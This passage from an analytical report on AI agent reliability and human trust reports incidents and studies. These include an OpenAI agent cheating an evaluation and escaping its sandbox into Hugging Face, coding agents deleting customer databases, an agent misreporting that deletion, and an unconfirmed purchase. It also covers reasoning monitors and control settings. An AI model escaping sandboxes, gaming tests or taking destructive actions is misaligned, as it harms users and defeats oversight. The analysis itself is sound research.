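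The pause was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI was also preparing to release a more capable model called Astra, which had no part in the attack. The company strengthened its safeguards because of both the break-in and Astra's capabilities.

A developer already relies on a model while training it with tools, because the model acts on real computers as it learns. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a severe alert goes off, the staff on duty are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, which addresses the cause more directly than monitoring does. It is hard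 to know in advance whether this will work on tasks unlike the ones in training.

The two customers changed their minds much faster. "I will never trust Replit again," Lemkin wrote on 18 July 2025, in a post that NDTV quotes. Within days, he told Fortune that the company's changes were "good, important steps on a journey". Crane advised other businesses to reconsider using Railway, but once he had his data back, he posted that he had always loved the service.

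Their relief is understandable, but recovering the data was evidence about the providers' backups, not about how likely the agents were to delete something else. Lemkin drew one lesson that fits the evidence better, telling Fortune that he would no longer believe the agent when it reported that it had destroyed his database, and would check for himself. His trust had the specificity that Lee and See recommend, since he lowered it for one function and kept using the product for others.

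### The cost so far

The known losses from these accidents are modest. Lemkin lost some time, PocketOS and its customers lost several days of work, and Hugging Face had some private data exposed and needed a large clean-up. None of these cases involved a reported injury or death. The most serious harms blamed on language models so far, such as the death of Adam Raine, followed conversations in which the model only produced text.

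There are two reasons to be careful with that record. Much of the recovery depended on arrangements that had little to do with the agents, such as Railway's off-site copies, and the next company may not have them. The public also knows about Replit and PocketOS because their customers wrote about them at length. A firm that loses data to an agent has no reason to tell anyone if it can restore the data, and may prefer not to if it can't.

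The systems involved were also among the most capable of their time. But people give the best models the most access and the hardest jobs, so that alone doesn't show that capability made them more dangerous. A weaker model in the PocketOS job might have deleted something sooner or failed to find the token.

The link with capability is clearer in the Hugging Face case. A weaker model would have been stuck in the sandbox, and its attempts to cheat would have done no harm. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it would hold, so it treated the evaluation as a low-stakes place to let a model misbehave. Christiano's low-stakes setting depends on the environment, not the system, but when a system can break out of its environment, the stakes depend on the system too. The same test can therefore be low-stakes for one model and high-stakes for its successor, and the developer may find this out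 only after the successor has escaped.

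## Do more capable systems fail less often, and less badly?

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face because they were good at attacking software, so in that case greater capability made the failure worse. One case can't show whether this is typical. Incident reports can't either, because companies give their newest models harder jobs and more access. A fair comparison requires giving old and new models the same tasks and permissions, which is possible in a controlled test.

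Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent works as an airline's customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times so that the researchers could check whether it succeeded consistently.

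### How the Princeton study scores reliability

Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. For results, the researchers calculate

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task that it always fails. A task that it solved half the time would score 0.

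Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. Agent A solves the same six tasks out of ten every time and never solves the other four, so its consistency is 1. Agent B succeeds in three attempts out of five on every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. If B really has a 60% chance on each attempt, it will solve about 99% of tasks at least once in five tries, but only about 8% all five times. A demonstration that shows only the best of five attempts at each task would make B look nearly perfect.

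The full consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses a similar amount of computation each time.

Robustness is how much of its success rate an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers made some of the agent's tools fail, changed the format of its data (for example, from "14:00" to "2:00 PM"), and reworded its instructions. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

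The researchers measured predictability by asking each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80%. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that solves 80% of tasks and reports 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help its owner find the 20% of tasks it failed.

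For safety, another language model read the records of each attempt and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. The severity weights are 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Then:

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 10 tasks out of 100, each time with low severity (0.25). Its safety score is 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. Another agent breaks a rule on two tasks out of 100, both times with high severity (1), and scores 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.98. The second agent scores better, but many companies would prefer ten small mistakes to two leaks of customer data. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report the frequency and severity of violations separately.

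The severity scale also weights the worst possible violation only four times as heavily as a minor one, whereas real losses can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. A study that uses this scale can show whether agents break rules less often, but not whether their worst failures are getting worse.

### What changed in two years of new models

The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose steadily. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, while the open web gives an agent on GAIA many more ways to go wrong.

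Outcome consistency stayed low in every model, and even the newest ones often failed a task they had solved on another attempt. Models tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task.

Some of this comes from the formula for consistency. A model that fails everything has a consistency of 1. If it improves until it succeeds half the time on every task, its consistency falls to 0, and rises again only with further improvement. A model can therefore become more capable while its consistency score stays flat. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

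The agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, and most scores were close to the maximum. They had more trouble with reworded instructions. On GAIA, several models did much worse when the instructions contained the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences that people type.

Calibration clearly improved. Older models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while the confidence of newer ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, came closer to their success rate. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates failures from successes, didn't improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the latest models. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 reported confidence that was even modestly useful for picking out failures. Someone supervising these agents could better estimate how many tasks failed, but often couldn't tell which ones.

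The safety results are the most encouraging. The newest models broke rules least, and most violations had low or moderate severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. The study is good evidence that ordinary rule-breaking has become rarer, but 130 attempts (26 airline tasks, five attempts each) are too few to show much about rare disasters. An agent that did something disastrous once in 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of causing no disaster in 130.

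τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but 24 of them contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so the researchers used the other 26. Nearly all the agents looked safer and more predictable on the corrected set. An agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so some of the unreliability in other studies may come from faulty tests.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and the language model that judged safety can make mistakes. They minimized the models' randomness where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. They also didn't test deliberate attacks, which researchers used to expose KataGo's worst play. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may behave differently.

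They also claim that tests like theirs could have given early warning of well-known failures, including the Replit deletion and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. That is plausible for the purchase, since a test can easily check whether an agent asks before it spends money. But they matched each failure to a measure after it happened and didn't test the products, so they haven't shown that the tests would have caught any of them.

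### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can report 100% confidence every time, so there would be no need to measure its reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but think it hardly matters in practice, because today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the models improve.

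The objection is stronger than that reply suggests, at least for consistency. An agent that succeeds in 99% of its attempts has an outcome consistency of at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)² = 0.96. The difficulty of next year's benchmarks doesn't matter to a company with one fixed job, so if its agent reaches 99% on that job, most of the worry about consistency disappears.

A 99% success rate doesn't limit how severe the failures in the other 1% can be, which could be anything from a typing error to a deleted database. The rate also applies only to the test conditions, so the agent might still do badly when customers phrase their requests differently.

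### Wrong answers where older models declined

A wrong answer usually does more harm than an admission of ignorance, because someone may act on it. Rabanser and colleagues cite *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 Nature paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues that compared successive versions of several families of language models. The larger and more heavily trained versions got more questions right, but they also gave wrong answers to questions that earlier versions had declined or avoided. The models tested are now several generations old.

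Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, includes more recent results from a test of 6,000 factual questions. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model doesn't get right on which it gives a wrong answer rather than declining. The rate ranged from 22% to 94% among 26 models.

Among Anthropic's models, the rate still rose with size, from 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among Google's, it fell from 92% for Gemini 3 Flash to 50% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were almost level at 89% and 90%. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the differences. Training is a more likely cause, since developers can teach a model of any size to decline to answer. OpenAI's newer small model, for example, declined half of the questions in an earlier test.

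A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Suppose a large model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 61%, meaning that it answers 61% of the remaining 40 wrongly instead of declining. It gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions. A small model that answers 20 correctly and has a rate of 26% gives about 21 wrong answers and declines 59. The two models give about the same number of wrong answers, but the large one gives three times as many correct answers. Stanford HAI in fact lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the three models with the strongest overall results on this test.

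The survey also covers a test of whether models can tell knowledge from belief. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when a user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models as a group were 62.6% accurate on users' false beliefs, compared with 52.5% for older ones. An improvement of that size would do little to protect a person with a mistaken belief about a medicine.

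### Succeeding half the time, or four times in five

METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It pays skilled people to do each task, most of which involve software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

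The two can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The curve behind these figures amounts to

odds of failure = (t / h)ᵇ

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls. At t = h the odds are 1, or one failure for each success. At the 80% horizon they are 1/4. For Opus 4.5, 27 and 289 minutes give a b of about 0.58. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the length at which the model succeeded 99% of the time would be about seven seconds.

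That last figure is a calculation, not a measurement. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But the calculation shows that a 50% horizon of several hours guarantees little to someone who needs a job done correctly almost every time.

On the same curve, with Opus 4.5's b, doubling the horizon cuts the odds of failure on a task of fixed length by about a third. Reducing the failure rate on that task from 20% to 2% would therefore take about six doublings, which means a horizon roughly 70 times longer. At four months per doubling, that would take about two years, or less if the curve were steeper.

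Horizons have grown very quickly. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of around 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks could measure properly, and an 80% horizon of about four hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Individual estimates are very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

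The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance. He is right that such a chart is a poor guide to what anyone can safely delegate. But reliability may still be improving. METR finds that the 80% horizon, the length of task that systems complete 80% of the time, has grown at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This makes sense because longer tasks have more steps at which a system can fail.

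An agent with a 50% success rate can still be consistent on many individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency on those tasks was at least 0.67. The agent would be quite dependable on the tasks it always solves if its owner could recognise them, which is why the poor discrimination on GAIA is such a problem.

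### Success on real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The November update added tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. In one, the models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

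How much harm a failure does depends partly on how easily a user can catch it. Models improve most on tasks with checkable answers, because developers can train them more easily on those tasks, but these are also the tasks where users can most easily catch mistakes. If a model recommends a poor research direction, the user may not find out for a year.

A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), summarises the success rates OpenAI has published for agents used by its own researchers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% by the November report. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved. The rates also varied widely by type of work,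 from 79% for monitoring models' training to 25% for writing the code that runs them, so an overall average would be a poor guide to any one job.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses company data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time in practice. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview is four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times hired people who are new to the work, and someone familiar with it might be up to ten times faster. The models and tasks also differ, but a gap this large is a good reason not to set an agent's permissions by its benchmark horizon.

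### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI counts 362 incidents in it for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. The OECD's monitor, which automatically searches the news in many languages, finds far more. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone and averaged 326 a month over six months, or about 3,900 a year. By November 2026, its running total of incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm) was about 18,935.

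The database's incident count rose by 55% in a year, but that is not a failure rate. If people used AI systems twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. AI use was widespread by then. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 88% of surveyed organisations use AI and that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. But surveys like this count someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who runs agents all day.

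Pan and colleagues want operators to publish how much people use each system, measured in task-hours or tool calls by agents, much as carmakers can report miles driven. Dividing the number of reported incidents by usage could then give a rate. Even so, a few bad weeks could distort a comparison between years, because failures tend to come in clusters.

Incident databases are biased toward failures that reach the news. Human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more accurate but slower to appear, and they rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automatic search covers more countries but depends on what journalists write about. Both can miss a mistake that an employee catches before it does any damage. Such near misses rarely get reported, so a system that has them every day can look as safe as one that has none.

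Many of the entries also aren't failures of AI systems. In two of the three 2025 incidents that Stanford HAI describes, criminals used AI for fraud, once to impersonate an actor and once to copy a shop's website, and the AI did what they wanted. The OECD monitor lists a warning from China's spy chief about AI and national security. The count could therefore rise because of more crime or public concern, even as the systems became more dependable.

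The OECD's researchers partly correct for media attention by comparing incidents with other AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the OECD's monitor, reports that incidents have stayed a stable share of all the AI-related events the monitor detects. According to the monitor's own page, they are a falling share of AI news. This makes the rising totals less alarming, but it doesn't show how often incidents happen relative to how much AI is used. More stories about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower the share of incidents without making AI any safer.

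A survey of companies avoids some of these problems because it asks the same questions each year. In results that Stanford HAI published with the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%, and the average per affected organisation may have barely changed. However, companies can report only the incidents they notice, and the survey left out China.

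### What the incidents cost

Adding up losses would measure severity better than counting incidents, because a count gives an offensive chatbot reply the same weight as a large theft. Charlotin's database of court cases includes some penalties, but it covers only one kind of failure and leaves out what the lawyers' clients lost. The largest American penalty involving a lawyer is about 37 times the median, so a few such cases could change a year's total even if the typical penalty stayed the same.

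Insurers' claims records are better suited to the question, because an insurer knows both how much it paid and how many policies it sold. But a claim can take years to settle, many losses are uninsured, and a company may tighten its controls to get a policy, so insured companies may not be typical.

Selective reporting would also distort any average of losses. The average will be too high if companies report only large losses, and could be too low if they settle the largest cases privately.

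### Judging frequency and severity separately

Newer models very probably fail less often on a task of fixed difficulty. METR's time horizons, OpenAI's success rates and the fall in rule-breaking on τ-bench all support this, although consistency is the main exception.

But people give more capable systems harder tasks. If a company doubles the length of its agent's tasks every time the 50% horizon doubles, METR's curve predicts no change in the failure rate. The number of failures can rise even when the failure rate falls. At OpenAI, agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold, while the failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54%. If the number of these tasks also grew 11-fold over the same months, researchers saw nearly eight times as many failures on them. The agents may still be worth using at OpenAI, because researchers there can easily throw away most failed attempts.

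There is less evidence on severity. Most violations on τ-bench were mild, but the agents worked in a simulated airline, where the stakes were held constant by design and no real company could be harmed. Outside a test, the severity of a failure depends mostly on what the agent can access, and owners tend to give better agents more access. A few agents have also found access that nobody meant to give them. Neither the benchmark scores nor the incident counts show that the worst failures are getting milder, and wider access is a reason to expect larger possible losses even as ordinary mistakes become rarer.

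## How do people decide how far to trust a system?

Companies rarely measure how often an agent fails at new work before giving it the wider access to do that work. Usually someone at the company has used the agent for a while, or has heard that it is good, and expects it to do the new work well enough.

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether they intended it for the present use.

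A driver whose navigation program has never been wrong has good evidence that it performs well, but she can't learn all its limits from that record. If she also knows that it uses a map stored last year, she will doubt it on a road that opened last month. She also has reason to worry about low bridges if she is driving a lorry and the program was designed for cars.

It is hard to base trust in a language model on its process or purpose. Even developers understand only part of how a model reaches an answer, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose against which to judge a new use. Users are left to judge by performance, which each of them sees on only a few tasks.

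Lee and See also describe how people use this information to form trust. People can reason from the evidence, but they also go by analogy or reputation, as hospitals did with Watson, and by how the system makes them feel. Those feelings can depend on things unrelated to reliability, such as wording. In research that Lee and See cite, dominant users tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred more tentative wording.

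### Too little trust and too much

Experiments have found people both too reluctant to follow a machine's advice and too willing.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence of reluctance to rely on algorithms. In its first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same application data. Some participants first worked through 15 practice cases, where they saw the model's predictions, their own or both, along with each student's actual result. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

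The model was more accurate than the participants. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen themselves do worse. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Four more experiments, with between 206 and 1,036 participants, supported this. In one of them the human forecaster was a stranger, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

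Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to find the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people for an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise. Everyone got the same advice, but those told it came from an algorithm moved their estimates about 45% of the way towards it, while those told it came from other people moved about 30%.

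People can also stop checking a machine that is usually right. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss its errors, because the advice came from a machine. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take control even as it crashed the plane.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

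These results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants received different feedback. People in the *Algorithm Appreciation* experiment hadn't seen the algorithm make any mistakes, so they could judge it only by the general reputation of algorithms. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every practice prediction, so they saw every error. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to trust an algorithm they had no experience with and to abandon it after seeing it err. The coding testers had approved a series of harmless commands, and each one gave them less reason to read the next.

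If feedback matters this much, people will lose trust in a chatbot fastest on tasks where they find out about its mistakes. A tourist it sends to a museum on the wrong day will be more careful next time. Someone who gets slightly bad pension advice from it may not find out for 20 years, and will go on trusting it with money.

Control also matters. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. In the first experiments, people had to use the algorithm's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Chatbot users can rewrite an answer or ask again, which may help explain why so many people keep using chatbots after seeing them make mistakes.

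Merely believing that a partner is a machine can change how well people work with it. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly played the part of the AI. Teams that thought they had an AI member did worse overall than all-human teams, although the difference was not significant on easy tasks. Because an expert played the AI, its lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap. The experiment involved only about 20 teams and no language model.

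### From one task to another

Nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task, so people who have seen it do one task have to guess what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that guess and whether it leads them to use a model for the right tasks.

The paper begins with an example in which a better model gives worse results. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user of the first model soon finds its limits and gives it only arithmetic. A user who sees the second model do advanced calculus reasonably assumes it can do all of mathematics. If 40 of her next 100 questions are about single-variable calculus, the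 model gets those 40 wrong, while the weaker model makes no mistakes for its user.

In general terms:

performance in use = sum over all questions of (share of uses on that question) × (1 if the model is right, 0 if it is wrong)

A benchmark fixes the shares in advance, so a model that answers everything another model can, and more, never scores lower. In use, people set the shares after seeing what the model can do. Vafa and colleagues prove that, for any two such models, some way of choosing questions makes the better one do worse. (The proof leaves out models that get everything right or everything wrong.)

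To find out how people decide how far to trust a system, researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to predict which pairs would change them, and used those pairs more often.

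People revised their views in patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. The model estimated that people would revise their view 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which fits Dietvorst's finding that people give a machine's errors a lot of weight. It also predicted that a failure on an easy question would lower people's expectations for a hard one, but that a success would do little to raise them.

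These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they can fail with a language model. In one case, participants saw that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had correctly worked out where football players ended up after swapping positions. They became more confident that it would solve a very similar puzzle, but it got that one wrong. In another case, it calculated an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic.

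Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. If b is a person's estimate of the chance that the model is right, then

score for one question = b if the model is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

They average this and divide by the highest average possible for that model. α sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

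At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them when mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. This implies that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it fails, and Alpaca about 61%. That small gap is based on only 500 pairs of questions and on beliefs that a program predicted. GPT-4 also makes fewer mistakes in total, but the score doesn't reflect this because it is divided by the highest possible score.

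It is still worrying that people were apparently no better at guessing where GPT-4 would fail than where a much weaker model would. However, the participants had seen only one answer and didn't know which model had produced it. Regular users see hundreds of answers, which could either improve their guesses or make them overconfident.

Professional experience doesn't necessarily help people judge how far to trust a system. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those using it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work more than 40% higher in quality.

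The researchers designed another task to be slightly too hard for the model. Consultants had to recommend a strategy for a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the spreadsheet was misleading without details from the interviews. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and some training in using it.

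Each consultant did only one of the two kinds of work, so the experiment didn't measure whether success with the model on one task made people careless on the next. It did show that skilled people can make mistakes by relying on a model, even on a task they could do without it. The training may have made the consultants more willing to use GPT-4 without helping them see where it would fail.

A newer model might well solve that task. The consultants would then have to find out what the new model gets wrong, and what they had learned about GPT-4 could mislead them.

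### From one version to the next

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting its predictions for them, even though they are now likely to be wrong.

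They tested the idea with an online game. Players had to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but this earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's advice also earned nothing on average, since 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

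Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, it stopped making some of its old mistakes, and their results improved. For another group, it also began making mistakes on objects it used to get right. Those players did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

A player could lose almost all of her income when Marvin becomes more accurate. If she has learned Marvin's old mistakes perfectly, she accepts only the 80% of advice that is right and earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the improved Marvin errs on 15% of objects, all of them among those she has learned to accept. Until she notices, she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

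Developers can easily cause this by accident. Bansal and colleagues trained programs on 200 records and then on 5,000 to predict outcomes such as whether a hospital patient would die. With one common method, the second version was clearly better overall, but it failed on 60% of the cases that the first had got right. Penalizing new errors during training reduced the problem, at first with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting the penalty to each user, and the benefit varied greatly between users.

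The game was artificial, since Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule and the players couldn't judge the objects for themselves. A chatbot's mistakes are much less regular, so its users probably understand them less exactly and would have less to relearn after an update. But they would also find it harder to notice that the mistakes had changed.

### How much freedom users give a coding agent

In ordinary work, experienced Claude Code users trust the agent to act without approval more often than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which let the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. When the paper appeared in February, the agent asked for approval of each action by default, so users had to choose full auto-approve.

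Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is everything the agent does from when it starts working until it stops.

The increase in auto-approval looks like trust growing with experience, and Anthropic interprets it that way, but the heaviest users may have wanted more automation from the start. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. The figures therefore don't prove that any one person became twice as willing to let the agent act alone.

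The longest stretches of work also grew. Most turns last less than a minute, but the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. It rose smoothly, even when new models came out. One would expect this if users carried their trust over from each version to the next, although the product also improved and people attempted bigger projects. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as many new users joined.

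Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It relies partly on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though it warns that this figure is not directly comparable with how long the agent works in practice. A user can reasonably refuse to leave an agent alone with a job it would fail half the time. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in customers delegating more.

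The study's most reassuring figure is that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. It comes from a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude itself classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data to check its classifications.

Even if the figure is right, the chance of an irreversible action grows with the number of actions an agent takes. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. In practice such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, like sending emails to customers, so many jobs would include none. The figure also doesn't measure harm. An unwanted email can't be unsent but may do no damage, while PocketOS's agent deleted a database with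 one action.

In the same sample, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate how much people were involved.

### Better supervision or fatigue?

Anthropic attributes the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions to experienced users supervising differently. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

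That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had what they needed.

The agent may also do more in each turn for experienced users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Experts here are people who know the subject of the task, and they haven't necessarily used Claude Code for long. But if new and experienced users differed by as much, interruptions would have fallen from about one per 100 actions to one per 133, even as they rose from 5% to 9% of turns.

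An interruption can also come too late. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

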